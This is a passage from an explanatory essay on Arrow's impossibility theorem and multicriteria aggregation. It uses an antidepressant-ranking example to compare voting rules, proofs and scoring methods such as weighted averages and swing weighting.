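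Simple majority meets all five conditions when there are only two alternatives, because a single comparison can't form a cycle. Kenneth May proved a stronger result in 1952, which Grossi (2021) sets out in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*. For two alternatives and an odd number of voters, simple majority is the only rule that always picks one winner, treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, and never makes a winner lose because it gained support.

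### A proof with decisive sets

The proof shows that any rule that meets the first four conditions must have a dictatorial criterion. It uses decisive sets, as does the proof that *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Goldman, 1998) reproduces from Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. In the proof, "above" means strictly above, and D is a set of one or more criteria.

- D is *decisive* for x over y if the overall ranking puts x above y whenever every criterion in D does, no matter how the other criteria rank them.
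- D is *almost decisive* for x over y if the overall ranking puts x above y whenever every criterion in D ranks x above y and every criterion outside D ranks y above x.

For example, under pairwise majority with five outcomes, any three outcomes form a decisive set for every pair. Every decisive set is also almost decisive, because the condition for almost decisiveness applies to fewer profiles.

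#### From one pair to every pair

Suppose D is almost decisive for A over B, and let C be any other alternative. Take any profile in which every criterion in D ranks A above C. Now move B and nothing else. On the criteria in D, put B between A and C. On all the other criteria, put B above both. Unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule gives a result for this new profile, and that result must have three features:

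- Every criterion ranks B above C, so by weak Pareto B is above C overall.
- The criteria in D rank A above B and all the others rank B above A, so A is above B overall.
- The overall ranking is transitive, so A is above C overall.

Moving B did not change the order of A and C on any criterion. By independence, A is therefore also above C overall in the original profile. This argument works for any profile in which the criteria in D rank A above C, so D is decisive for A over C.

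A similar argument replaces A instead of B. Take any profile in which every criterion in D ranks C above B, and move only A. On the criteria in D, put A between C and B, and on the others put it below both. Every criterion now ranks C above A, so C is above A overall. A is above B overall because D is almost decisive for A over B, so C is above B overall. By independence, C is also above B in the original profile, so D is decisive for C over B.

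With these two arguments, we can replace either member of a pair with a third alternative. Repeated replacements lead from A over B to A over C, then to B over C, B over A, C over A, C over B and back to A over B. These are all the ordered pairs of three alternatives, and the same replacements reach every pair in a longer list. A set that is almost decisive for one pair is therefore decisive for all pairs. Grossi calls a version of this result the contagion lemma.

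#### From a larger set to a smaller one

Now suppose D is decisive and has at least two criteria. Split it into two parts, D₁ and D₂, with at least one criterion in each. Starr and Moon (2010) consider the following profile, in which any further alternatives can go below these three:

| Criteria | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Those in D₁ | A, B, C |
| Those in D₂ | B, C, A |
| All others | C, A, B |

Every criterion in D ranks B above C, so B is above C overall. There are now two possibilities for A and C.

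Only the criteria in D₁ rank A above C, and all the others rank C above A. If A is above C overall, then by independence A is above C overall in every profile with that same pattern. D₁ is therefore almost decisive for A over C, and so decisive for every pair.

If A is not above C overall, then C is at least as high as A. B is above C, so by transitivity B is above A. The criteria in D₂ rank B above A, and all the rest rank A above B. D₂ is therefore almost decisive for B over A, and so decisive for every pair.

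Either way, D contains a smaller decisive set.

#### The dictatorial criterion

By weak Pareto, the set of all the criteria is decisive. Any decisive set with more than one member contains a smaller decisive set. The number of criteria is finite, so repeatedly choosing a smaller decisive set ends with a single decisive criterion. With the five antidepressant outcomes, this takes at most four steps. The overall ranking puts x above y whenever that one criterion does, for every pair and in every profile, so the criterion is dictatorial, which completes the proof.

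### Why the proof leads back to Condorcet

The profile in the second half of the proof is Condorcet's cycle again, with groups of criteria in place of single ones. The cycle shows why majority rule fails. In the opening example, A beats B on symptom relief and safety, B beats C on symptom relief and tolerability, and C beats A on tolerability and safety. Two criteria support each win, but no criterion supports all three wins.

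The main step in Grossi's version of the proof is to show that, under Arrow's conditions, the criteria common to any two decisive sets also form a decisive set. Majorities don't have this property, because two majorities out of three criteria may share only one criterion, which is not a majority. A rule can have the property only if all its decisive sets share some criterion, and that criterion is then decisive alone.

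Two proofs from 2025 derive the theorem more directly from Condorcet's cycle. D'Antoni (2025), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, takes any non-dictatorial rule that meets the other conditions and shows how to find a profile that leads to a contradiction. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extend D'Antoni's method from strict rankings to rankings with ties.

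Livson and Prokopenko assume that the rule always gives a transitive ranking. They show that the same sets of criteria then prevail for every pair, and that strict rankings never produce an overall tie. Next they look for a smallest set of criteria that can put one alternative above another when all the other criteria rank the two the opposite way. If that set has only one criterion, that criterion is dictatorial. If it has more, they split it in two. One part ranks the alternatives ABC, the other part CAB, and the criteria outside the set BCA.

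The whole set ranks A above B, so A is above B overall. Only the second part ranks C above B, and it is too small to prevail, so B is above C. Only the first part ranks A above C, and it is also too small, so C is above A. These three rankings form a cycle, which contradicts the assumption that the rule always gives a transitive ranking.

Livson and Prokopenko also prove a stronger result than Arrow's. A rule that meets all the conditions except transitivity must, for some profile, produce a cycle that runs through every alternative. With eight antidepressant classes, some possible profile therefore puts all eight in one cycle, so cycles are not always confined to the middle of the list, below a clear winner. The actual antidepressant data do not produce a cycle of all eight.

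### Does a weaker kind of ordering help?

The theorem's demand for a full ranking can be relaxed slightly, so that "strictly above" must still be transitive but "level with" need not be. Allan Gibbard showed that this leaves only what he called liberum veto oligarchies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under such a rule, x goes above y overall if every criterion in a fixed group ranks x above y, and x cannot go above y if any criterion in that group ranks y above x.

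When the group includes every criterion, one such rule is very close to dominance. It ranks x above y when every criterion does and otherwise ranks them level. In the antidepressant example, it orders the nine unanimous pairs and leaves the other 19 level (own calculation). Hypericum is level with both low-dose SARI and SNRI, even though low-dose SARI is above SNRI. The rule is consistent in a limited sense, but it can't choose between the two leading treatments.

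A smaller group would settle more pairs, but the rule would ignore the outcomes outside the group whenever the group agrees. If the group contains only one criterion, that criterion is dictatorial.

### How Borda's rule violates independence in the example

Borda's rule ties Hypericum and low-dose SARI at 31 points each. On early remission, the order at the top is low-dose SARI, SNRI, Hypericum. If SNRI dropped below Hypericum on that outcome and nothing else changed, Hypericum would still be ahead of low-dose SARI on two outcomes and behind it on three. But Hypericum would gain a point for having SNRI below it and win by 32 to 31 (own calculation).

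This violates independence, because each criterion ranks Hypericum and low-dose SARI in the same order as before. Low-dose SARI still beats Hypericum by 3 criteria to 2 under pairwise majority. Kemeny's rule also still ranks it higher, because the majorities still form no cycle.

The change is plausible. In the model of Evrenoglou and colleagues that shares information between similar outcomes, SNRI falls just below Hypericum on early remission, with a score of 0.80 against 0.81. That model changes other scores too, so it doesn't isolate the effect of this swap, but it shows that SNRI's position is uncertain enough to matter. Under Borda's rule, evidence about a third drug can determine which of the other two comes first.

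According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerry Mackie thinks the word "irrelevant" is misleading here. Ralph Nader was on the ballot with George W. Bush and Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election, so he was relevant in the ordinary sense. But Arrow's condition requires the overall order of Bush and Gore to be the same whatever voters think of Nader. SNRI is likewise a real option in the antidepressant example.

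### What happens when an option leaves the list

A related problem arises when an alternative drops out altogether. If alternative z leaves the list and the rankings of the rest stay as they were, each remaining alternative x loses the Borda points it earned by ranking above z. Its new count is

B(x) − n(x, z)

Low-dose SARI ranks above SNRI on all five outcomes, while Hypericum does so on only four. Deleting SNRI therefore takes five points from low-dose SARI and four from Hypericum, and Hypericum wins. Deleting placebo instead has the opposite effect, because Hypericum ranks above placebo on all five outcomes and low-dose SARI does so on four.

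The table shows the effect of each change on the Borda counts of the two leading treatments (own calculations).

| Change to the example | Hypericum | Low-dose SARI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 31 |
| SNRI moves below Hypericum on early remission | 32 | 31 |
| SNRI leaves the list | 27 | 26 |
| Placebo leaves the list | 26 | 27 |
| Both SNRI and placebo leave the list | 22 | 22 |
| All but these two leave the list | 2 | 3 |

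SNRI and placebo are both dominated, so neither is a serious candidate for first place, yet including or excluding them can change which treatment wins. Borda's rule gives a tie when placebo is in the list, but low-dose SARI wins when it is removed. This matters because trials need placebo as a comparator, while a doctor who has already decided to prescribe a drug may not consider placebo an option.

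One response is to delete every dominated alternative before counting. Here that leaves only the two leading treatments, and low-dose SARI wins by 3 to 2, because Borda's rule is the same as simple majority when there are two alternatives. But the result then depends heavily on which alternatives are dominated, and in this example two differences of 0.01 determine that.

### Arrow's condition is not stability under deletion

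Arrow's independence condition differs from stability under deletion, which requires that deleting an option not change the order of the rest. Independence compares two profiles with the same list of alternatives, so we can test it by moving SNRI down on one outcome. To test stability, we remove SNRI from the list and keep the rankings of the remaining alternatives the same.

The confusion may go back to Arrow. To support his independence condition, he described an election in which a candidate dies after the vote, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how voters ranked the dead candidate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is natural to suppose that voters' preferences stay the same in this story and only the list of available candidates changes. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken his condition for a different one. Georges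 Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman defended Arrow in 1991.

A variant of Borda's rule shows that stability does not guarantee independence. Suppose analysts compute the Borda counts once, from all eight classes, and keep using them when a class becomes unavailable. Deleting SNRI then has no effect, and the leaders stay tied at 31 points. But if SNRI had ranked lower on early remission, the leaders' counts would have been 32 and 31, so the variant still violates Arrow's independence condition.

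If the analysts instead apply a rule afresh to each shorter list, any rule that violates independence must change the order of the remaining alternatives after some deletion. To see why, suppose no deletion ever changes that order. The analysts can then delete every alternative except x and y without changing the order of those two. With only x and y left, the rule can use only how each criterion orders them. Their order in the full list must therefore depend only on the same information, which is Arrow's independence condition.

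The reverse does not hold for choices of a single winner. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) defines *contraction consistency* as the requirement that a candidate chosen from a list must still be chosen from any shorter list that includes it, if voters' preferences stay the same. Pairwise majority satisfies Arrow's condition, but any rule that follows the majority when two alternatives are left will violate contraction consistency in Condorcet's cycle. If the rule chooses A from the three treatments, deleting B leaves A against C, and C wins by 2 to 1. If it chooses B or C, deleting a different treatment makes the chosen one lose in the same way.

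### What each rule gives up

Every rule that works from rankings fails at least one of Arrow's conditions, but different rules fail different ones. Pairwise majority fails overall ordering, as the cycle shows. Restricting it to profiles without cycles would satisfy that condition but violate unrestricted domain.

Borda's rule gives up independence, and so does Kemeny's. Violations by Kemeny's rule are harder to find, because they arise only when there is a cycle or a tied pair. Grossi gives an example by Peyton Young with 60 voters and three alternatives:

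| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 23 | A, B, C |
| 17 | B, C, A |
| 2 | B, A, C |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 8 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 33 votes to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. Kemeny's rule breaks this cycle by reversing the narrowest majority, A's win over B, and gives the ranking BCA. If every voter then moves C to last place, A still beats B by 33 to 27, but the cycle is gone and Kemeny's rule gives ABC. The winner changes from B to A even though no voter has changed the order of A and B.

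The separate analyses of the antidepressant data have the same problem lower in the ranking. Kemeny's rule puts rMAO-A above NaSSa, although NaSSa is ahead on three of the five outcomes. If TCA, SNRI and SSRI all dropped to the bottom on every outcome, the cycles would disappear and the rule would put NaSSa above rMAO-A (own calculation).

By the theorem, Copeland's rule must violate independence too. It accepts every profile, always gives a ranking, respects unanimity and treats all criteria alike, so independence is the only condition it can fail.

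A *lexicographic rule* orders the criteria by importance and ranks each pair of alternatives by the most important criterion on which they differ. This rule always gives a ranking and compares each pair without reference to any other alternative, but its most important criterion is dictatorial in Arrow's sense. If early response comes first, Hypericum wins, and the other four outcomes have no effect on the ranking because there are no ties on early response. If early remission comes first, low-dose SARI wins.

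Even weak Pareto is necessary for the theorem. A rule that always ranks the alternatives alphabetically meets the other four conditions because it ignores the criteria.

The table below summarizes the four main rules. The last column shows whether two alternatives always keep their order when a third is removed from the list and the rule is applied again. This property is not one of Arrow's conditions.

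| Rule | Unrestricted domain | Overall ordering | Weak Pareto | Independence | No dictatorial criterion | Order stable under deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Borda | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kemeny, with a fixed tie-break | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lexicographic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

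## Does Arrow's theorem apply to criteria as it does to voters?

The proof of Arrow's theorem applies equally to rankings from voters and rankings from criteria. If a rule for combining outcomes satisfies unrestricted domain, overall ordering, weak Pareto and independence, one outcome is dictatorial. Whether a rule for criteria should satisfy these conditions is disputed, since Arrow defended them with voters in mind.

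### The case for treating criteria as voters

Kenneth May applied the theorem to criteria in 1954, three years after Arrow published it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experimenters had found that people who compare options two at a time often end up with cyclic preferences. May proposed that this happens because people prefer whichever option is better on more criteria, which can produce Condorcet's cycle in one person's preferences. He concluded that we should expect cyclic preferences when criteria conflict. Arrow and Raynaud later applied the same framework to industrial decisions.

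Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to the choice between scientific theories. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that many ways of weighing these are equally rational. Okasha treats each criterion as a voter that ranks the theories, and finds Arrow's conditions about as reasonable here as in politics. If he is right, no way of combining the rankings is acceptable, which is a worse problem than the one Kuhn raised. The problem does not arise with only two theories, as in Kuhn's examples, but climate scientists, for instance, compare many models at once.

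Okasha prefers to avoid Arrow's impossibility result by giving the aggregation rule more information than rankings. Stegenga, in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that scientists will often have this information.

Before medical researchers can rank treatments, they have to combine different kinds of evidence, which is a related problem. Stegenga (2011), in *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, gives the example of influenza, which could spread by direct contact, on large droplets from coughs and sneezes, or on tiny particles that travel a long way through the air. Epidemiological patterns, animal experiments, mathematical models and clinical experience may support different rankings of these three hypotheses. Stegenga replaces voters with kinds of evidence and proves the corresponding version of Arrow's theorem. He uses only rankings because scientists can often tell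 which hypothesis the evidence favours but not by how much.

One of the methods he has in mind is the evidence hierarchy of evidence-based medicine. If a panel follows randomised trials whenever they favour one hypothesis over another, and looks at other evidence only when they do not, then randomised trials are dictatorial in Arrow's sense.

### Can a criterion change its ranking?

The main objection is to unrestricted domain. A voter can change her mind about the same candidates, but Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that a moral criterion can rank given alternatives in only one way. It therefore makes no sense to require a rule that can handle other rankings.

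Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, makes the objection precise with a small model of science with two criteria, fit to the data and simplicity. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways if ties are allowed, so two criteria give more than two billion profiles. In one version of the model, at most 511 of these profiles can occur, one for each possible body of data.

In this model, theories can be ranked by simplicity in only one way, because a theory's content determines how simple it is. Their ranking by fit can vary with the data, but some rankings are impossible. For example, a straight line is a special case of a parabola, so the best parabola always fits the data at least as well as the best straight line.

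These restrictions matter because the usual proofs of the theorem assume that three alternatives can be ranked in any order on every criterion. If one criterion is price and the price list is fixed, the drugs can be ranked in only one order on that criterion, so these proofs do not apply.

Some medical criteria, such as price or the number of doses a day, are like simplicity, but most outcomes are more like fit. A drug's true effect on nausea may be as fixed as a theory's simplicity, but nobody can work it out without trials. Arrow's reason for unrestricted domain was that people may have to choose a rule before they know the rankings, as a panel does when it commits itself to a method before the results arrive.

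Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, reports another reason, from Serge-Christophe Kolm, that applies even once the rankings are known. Kolm's reason is that justifying a choice requires considering what one would have chosen if the rankings had been different.

Arrow's theorem can apply even when the panel can rule out many profiles in advance. For example, the panel would be very surprised if placebo came first on early response, so it hardly needs a rule for that case. Suppose only that the trials could have ranked Hypericum, low-dose SARI and SNRI in any order, with or without ties, on each of the five outcomes. By independence, the other five classes cannot affect the order of these three. The theorem therefore applies to the three on their own, and one outcome must dictate their order.

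### What a fixed criterion makes possible

Okasha accepts that simplicity is probably fixed and that he overlooked this in 2011. He replies that many smaller sets of profiles still lead to an impossibility, so showing that some profiles cannot occur is not enough to avoid it. He reports an example by John Weymark of a rule that meets all Arrow's other conditions when there are two criteria without ties and one of them is fixed. Weymark also showed that, in this case, one of the criteria dictates the order of at least one pair among any three alternatives.

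Such a rule is easy to construct. Suppose A is always the cheapest of three treatments and C the most expensive, while their efficacy ranking can vary. The rule puts A first and orders B and C by efficacy. Nothing beats A on both criteria, so the rule satisfies weak Pareto. Price does not decide between B and C, and efficacy does not decide between A and the others, so neither criterion is dictatorial. But no panel would accept a rule that puts A first even when it is the least effective treatment.

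A fixed criterion does not protect pairwise majority from cycles either. If the treatments rank ABC on price, they can still rank BCA and CAB on two outcomes. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is Condorcet's cycle. Hurley and Morreau are right that some criteria cannot vary, but this alone does not produce a good rule.

A different restriction on profiles may help when the criteria are kinds of evidence. Stegenga found it hard to imagine any reason for excluding profiles apart from the wish to avoid the theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eleonora Cresto and Diego Tajer offered such a reason in 2020. They argue that confirmational holism, the view that evidence tests a hypothesis only together with many background assumptions, restricts the possible profiles enough to block Stegenga's argument.

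Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, objects more generally that combining evidence differs from social choice in relevant ways, and that an impossibility theorem draws attention to the wrong issues. Neither this reply nor the one from holism helps much with weighing benefits against harms. Holism is about how evidence supports hypotheses, but a panel that knew every drug's effects exactly would still have to weigh relief against side effects.

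### One method for many decisions

A guideline organisation rarely designs a method for a single list of drugs. It may use the same method for depression, asthma and high blood pressure, with "treatment A" standing for a different drug each time. This suggests another reply to Hurley and Morreau, which is to treat Arrow's alternatives as labels. The labels can appear in any order on price, even if particular drugs have only one possible price ranking.

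Morreau and Okasha both think this reading is likely to cause confusion. It makes unrestricted domain easier to satisfy, but it also implicitly strengthens independence. If A and B are only labels, the rule must treat two pairs of treatments alike whenever the criteria rank both pairs in the same pattern.

Morreau prefers to state this stronger condition, called *neutrality*, openly. He replaces unrestricted domain with *richness*, which requires every possible pattern of rankings of three alternatives to occur somewhere among the admissible profiles, though not necessarily with the same three alternatives each time. He proves that if the set of profiles is rich and the number of criteria is finite, no rule that always gives a ranking can satisfy neutrality, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship together.

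A rich set of profiles can be small. In his model of science, Morreau constructs one with 12 theories and 52 bodies of data, even though the simplicity ranking never changes.

Neutrality is the weak point of this result. Morreau sees no reason why fit and simplicity should have the same relative importance in ecology as in physics. Similarly, a panel may accept nausea from a cancer drug that it would not accept from a hay fever tablet. Neutrality is more plausible when a method covers only one disease, but the decisions are then less varied and so further from meeting the richness condition.

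### Impossibility within a single profile

Some economists, notably Paul Samuelson, rejected Arrow's use of many profiles. They wanted to rank social states from people's actual preferences, with no requirement linking that ranking to the one that other preferences would produce. Independence is such a requirement, so it does not constrain the ranking when there is only one profile.

In 1976 Parks, and separately Kemp and Ng, proved versions of the theorem for this case. They replaced independence with neutrality within one profile:

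If every criterion orders x and y the same way as it orders z and w, the overall ranking must do so too.

Neutrality serves the same purpose in the single-profile proof as independence does in Arrow's. Arrow's proof changes an alternative's position in the rankings, derives the result, and uses independence to apply part of that result to the original profile. With only one profile, the rankings can't be changed. The single-profile proof instead uses other alternatives that are already ranked in the pattern it needs, and neutrality allows the result for those alternatives to be applied to the original ones.

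Morreau's theorem applies only if the profile is rich, meaning that it contains every possible pattern of rankings of three alternatives. One criterion can rank three alternatives in 13 ways, counting ties, so five criteria allow 13⁵ = 371,293 patterns. Eight treatments give only 336 ordered groups of three, and a single profile would need at least 73 treatments to contain every pattern (own calculations). Smaller profiles may still cause problems, but the theorem does not cover them.

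In the antidepressant example, TCA is ahead of both placebo and SSRI on the two benefit outcomes and behind both on the other three. A neutral rule must therefore rank TCA the same way against placebo as against SSRI. The table gives the differences in score (own calculations), with a plus where TCA is ahead.

| Outcome | TCA against placebo | TCA against SSRI |
|---|---|---|
| Early response | +0.57 | +0.07 |
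| Early remission | +0.56 | +0.10 |
| Adverse events | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Loss to follow-up | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Loss to follow-up due to adverse events | −0.51 | −0.16 |

A panel could reasonably decide that TCA's large advantage over placebo in benefit is worth the side effects and that its small advantage over SSRI is not. Neutrality rules out this combination because each criterion ranks TCA relative to the alternative the same way in both cases, and under neutrality only these rankings can affect the decision.

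The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection with an example about money. When money is taken from Peter to help Paul, one person favors the transfer and one opposes it, whether Peter is rich and Paul poor or the reverse. A neutral rule therefore cannot approve of the transfer in the first case and disapprove of it in the second. Samuelson ridiculed the condition with a similar story about redistributing chocolate.

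The dictator in a single-profile theorem may also be harmless. Aanund Hylland pointed out that, with one profile, a dictator is just someone whose preferences match the outcome, which can happen in a democratic vote. In the antidepressant example, loss to follow-up for any reason is a dictator in this sense because its ranking matches the majority ranking, even though it counted for only one vote in five.

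### Do the other conditions suit criteria?

*Non-dictatorship* can rule out harmless cases even when there are many profiles. Suppose a panel compares treatments on three criteria: the percentages of patients who leave a study because of adverse events, for other reasons, and in total. If the first two criteria rank a pair of treatments the same way, so does the total. If they rank the pair in opposite ways, the total determines the majority. Pairwise majority therefore always gives the same ranking as the total, which makes the total dictatorial in Arrow's sense even though the rule treats all three criteria equally.

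A panel may also want one criterion to dominate. Unlike a political dictator, who overrides other people, a panel that puts survival first overrides only its own lesser concerns. Okasha considers a similar view of science, in which fit to the data always comes first and criteria such as simplicity only break ties. One difficulty he sees is that someone still has to rank the remaining criteria. Another is that data contain errors, so a theory that fits them slightly better may be the worse theory.

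The second difficulty, just as serious in medicine, is that a lexicographic rule lets an estimated survival of 90.1% against 90.0% outweigh any difference in side effects. Ignoring small differences avoids this but can produce a cycle, even with only two criteria. Suppose survival is 90.0% on A, 89.4% on B and 88.8% on C, C is tolerated best and A worst, and the panel ignores survival differences below one percentage point. Then B beats A and C beats B on tolerability, but A beats C on survival.

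Fairness requires equal treatment of voters, but not of criteria. Weighting criteria unequally does not avoid the theorem, however, because equal treatment is not one of Arrow's conditions. Suppose three criteria rank the alternatives ABC, BCA and CAB, with weights of 40%, 30% and 30%. Under weighted majority, A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 60 to 40, which is a cycle. Giving one criterion more than half the total weight would prevent such cycles, but it would also make that criterion a dictator, which Arrow's conditions rule out.

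Some theorists support *independence* because rules that violate it invite insincere voting. Under Borda's rule, for example, voters can help their favourite by insincerely ranking its main rival last. This argument does not apply to criteria such as adverse events, because there is no voter to misreport the ranking. The people who choose the criteria can still influence the result, but independence does not prevent this.

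For example, a panel might decide to keep only one of two dropout outcomes. If it keeps loss to follow-up due to adverse events, Hypericum beats low-dose SARI by 25 Borda points to 24. If it keeps loss to follow-up for any reason, low-dose SARI wins by 27 to 24 (own calculations). The pairwise majority result also changes, from a tie in the first case to a win for low-dose SARI in the second, even though that rule satisfies independence. The best protection is to choose the outcomes before seeing the results.

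*Weak Pareto* can mislead when the list of criteria is incomplete. Stegenga imagines two doctors who each report giving the same patient a drug that is known to help. Each report is good news by itself, but the two drugs together are lethal. Similarly, Hypericum is ahead of SSRI on all five outcomes, yet it may be the worse choice for someone whose other medicines interact with it. Adding the risk of interactions as a criterion solves this, because Hypericum is then no longer ahead on every criterion.

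### The dispute in engineering design

Engineers face the same problem in trade studies, which compare possible designs on criteria such as cost, schedule and performance. George Hazelrigg raised the concern that Arrow's theorem rules out any rational method of combining such criteria. Scott and Antonsson (2000) later defended multicriteria methods in design against the theorem, but Franssen (2005) argued that the theorem applies to these methods.

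*Deflecting Arrow by Aggregating Rankings of Multiple Correlated Criteria According to Borda* (2016) answers Hazelrigg by recommending Borda's rule. Drawing on work by the mathematician Donald Saari, it argues that Borda's is the only non-dictatorial rule giving points for places that meets the requirements of a rational procedure while using complete information. Borda's rule still violates Arrow's independence condition, so this is an argument for replacing Arrow's conditions with others.

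That violation is a greater problem in design than in most elections. Bouyssou and colleagues point out that the list of candidates is usually given in an election, whereas in decision aiding the list of options is seldom given and can change during the work. Suppose design A beats design B on two criteria out of three, so Borda's rule ranks A first by two points to one. B's supporters can reverse this without misreporting anything, by submitting two more versions of B, each slightly worse than the last on every criterion but still ahead of A on the third. B then wins by seven points to six (own calculation).

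Hazelrigg's conclusion is also stronger than the theorem supports. Bouyssou and colleagues argue that the impossibility results show only that any method involves compromises, not that multicriteria methods are doomed, as earlier critics thought. *Scientific rationality by degrees* (2017) defends theory choice similarly, arguing that the theorem is a threat only if rationality is all or nothing, and that a choice can be rational enough without meeting every condition.

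Unlike an electorate, a design team also has overall preferences of its own. Bouyssou and colleagues give the example of a decision-maker who is sure that x and y are both better than z but hesitates between x and y. She needs help only with that pair, and can use her firm judgements to test or adjust the method. A panel confident that Hypericum and low-dose SARI are both better than TCA could likewise reject any set of weights that puts TCA first.

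## Can scores and weights avoid the impossibility?

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. A panel usually knows more, such as the percentage of patients who respond to each drug. A rule that uses this information can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, but only if the scores on different criteria are comparable in some way.

### What scores measure

Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework in 1970 by replacing each ranking with a set of numerical scores. His framework concerns people's welfare, but it works the same way for criteria. A score's scale determines how much information it carries and which changes to the numbers preserve that information.

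| Scale | Changes that lose no information | What these changes preserve | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Order | Mild, moderate, severe |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Order and the relative size of differences | Temperature in °C |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Order, relative size of differences, and ratios | Weight in kilograms |

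These scales describe one criterion at a time. List, in *Social Choice Theory*, also defines what it takes to compare scores across people, or here across criteria:

- *Levels* are comparable if any change to the scores has to be the same for every criterion. It then makes sense to say that a drug is better on tolerability than on efficacy.
- *Units* are comparable if the multiplier has to be the same for every criterion, although the added constants may differ. It then makes sense to say that a gain in efficacy is larger than a loss in tolerability.

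Arrow's own framework has ordinal scales and no comparability.

### Why interval scales are not enough

Sen's Theorem 8\*2 shows that moving from ordinal to interval scales does not remove the impossibility if scores still cannot be compared across criteria. The theorem restates independence for scores, so it requires the overall order of two alternatives to depend only on their scores.

Two scores on an interval scale carry no more information than their order. Suppose A scores 60 and B scores 50 on efficacy. Multiplying by 7 and subtracting 330 turns these scores into 90 and 20. On an interval scale this is only a change of units, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, so an aggregation rule must give the same result for both pairs. With a suitable multiplier and constant, any pair of scores can be turned into any other pair in the same order. If scores are not comparable across criteria,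 each criterion can have its own multiplier and constant.

The rule must therefore rank A and B the same way in any two profiles if each criterion's ordering of A and B is the same in both. So it can use only rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies. A third alternative would give a standard for judging whether the gap between A and B is large, but under independence the rule can't use it.

Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, object that Sen's framework cannot distinguish a real change in well-being from a change of measurement scale. This matters in medicine, where a rise in the response rate from 60% to 90% clearly means that more patients responded, not that the units changed.

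A rule that adds up such percentages satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. But it gives one more remission the same weight as one avoided case of nausea. The trial data cannot justify that choice, because it depends on a judgement about what matters to patients.

There are several ways to make the comparison. List reports that comparable levels, comparable units or a common zero point are each enough to satisfy Arrow's conditions:

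- With comparable levels, a rule can rank each alternative by its worst score.
- With comparable units, it can add the scores.
- With a common zero, it can count the criteria on which each alternative falls below zero, using one fixed criterion to break ties.

If placebo is the zero point in the antidepressant example, Hypericum does not fall below zero on any of the five outcomes, and low-dose SARI falls below zero on one (own calculation).

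### Stating an exchange rate

The most direct way to make units comparable is to state an exchange rate. Suppose drug X brings 40 of every 100 patients into remission and causes nausea in 30, while drug Y brings 35 into remission and causes nausea in 15. If a panel decides that one extra remission is worth two extra cases of nausea, X's five extra remissions make up for ten extra cases. X causes 15 extra cases, so Y is better.

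The same judgement gives each drug a score:

V = remissions − ½ × cases of nausea

X scores 25 and Y scores 27.5. If the panel thought one remission was worth four cases of nausea, X would be better. The drugs tie when one remission is worth three cases, so the panel only needs to decide whether it is worth more or less than that.

### The additive value model

The *additive value model* extends this idea to any number of criteria:

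V(a) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a)

Here vᵢ(a) is the value of alternative a on criterion i, usually from 0 for a chosen worst level to 1 for a chosen best level. The weights wᵢ are positive and add up to 1. The value need not rise in a straight line. For example, a panel may care more about reducing pain from severe to moderate than from mild to none.

The model needs *preferential independence*, which means that when alternatives are equal on some criteria, the trade-offs between the other criteria do not depend on those shared levels. For instance, the amount of nausea a patient would accept for a better chance of remission must be the same whether both drugs cause drowsiness or neither does. The condition fails if drowsy patients sleep through the nausea and would therefore accept more of it. The panel could then combine nausea and drowsiness into one criterion.

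An additive model can represent a complete and transitive ranking based on three or more criteria if the criteria are preferentially independent and some technical conditions hold. If there are only two criteria, the ranking must satisfy a further condition.

Adding scores also lets a good score on one criterion make up for any bad score on another. *Step 6*, a European Commission training course (Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna, 2019), illustrates this with a monkey choosing lunch. One option scores 9 for safety and 2 for taste, another scores 1 and 10, and a third scores 5 on both. The ordinary average is 5.5 for the first two and 5.0 for the third, so the dangerous meal ties for first place. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, penalises unbalanced scores and ranks the third option highest.

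### Weights depend on ranges

The weights in an average are trade-offs between criteria, so Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna warn against the common view that they measure importance. The weights determine how much of an advantage on one criterion offsets a disadvantage on another, and this also depends on the range that each scale covers.

*Swing weighting* takes the range into account. The panel imagines a treatment at the worst level on every criterion and decides which criterion would be most valuable to improve from worst to best. That improvement, or "swing", gets 100 points. The panel scores the other swings relative to it, then divides each score by the total to get the weights.

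Suppose the remission scale runs from 30% to 50% and the nausea scale from 30% down to 10%. If the panel considers the nausea swing half as valuable as the remission swing, the weights are ⅓ for nausea and ⅔ for remission. With straight-line values, drug X scores 0.33 and drug Y scores 0.42. Because both scales cover 20 percentage points, these weights again make one remission worth as much as avoiding two cases of nausea.

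Suppose the nausea scale starts at 50% instead of 30%. This doubles its swing, so it should now count as much as the remission swing, with both weights at ½. Y still wins, by 0.56 to 0.50. But if the panel keeps the old weights, one remission becomes worth four cases of nausea, and X wins by 0.50 to 0.46.

In general, if each scale covers a range of rᵢ units and values are straight lines, one unit on criterion i is worth

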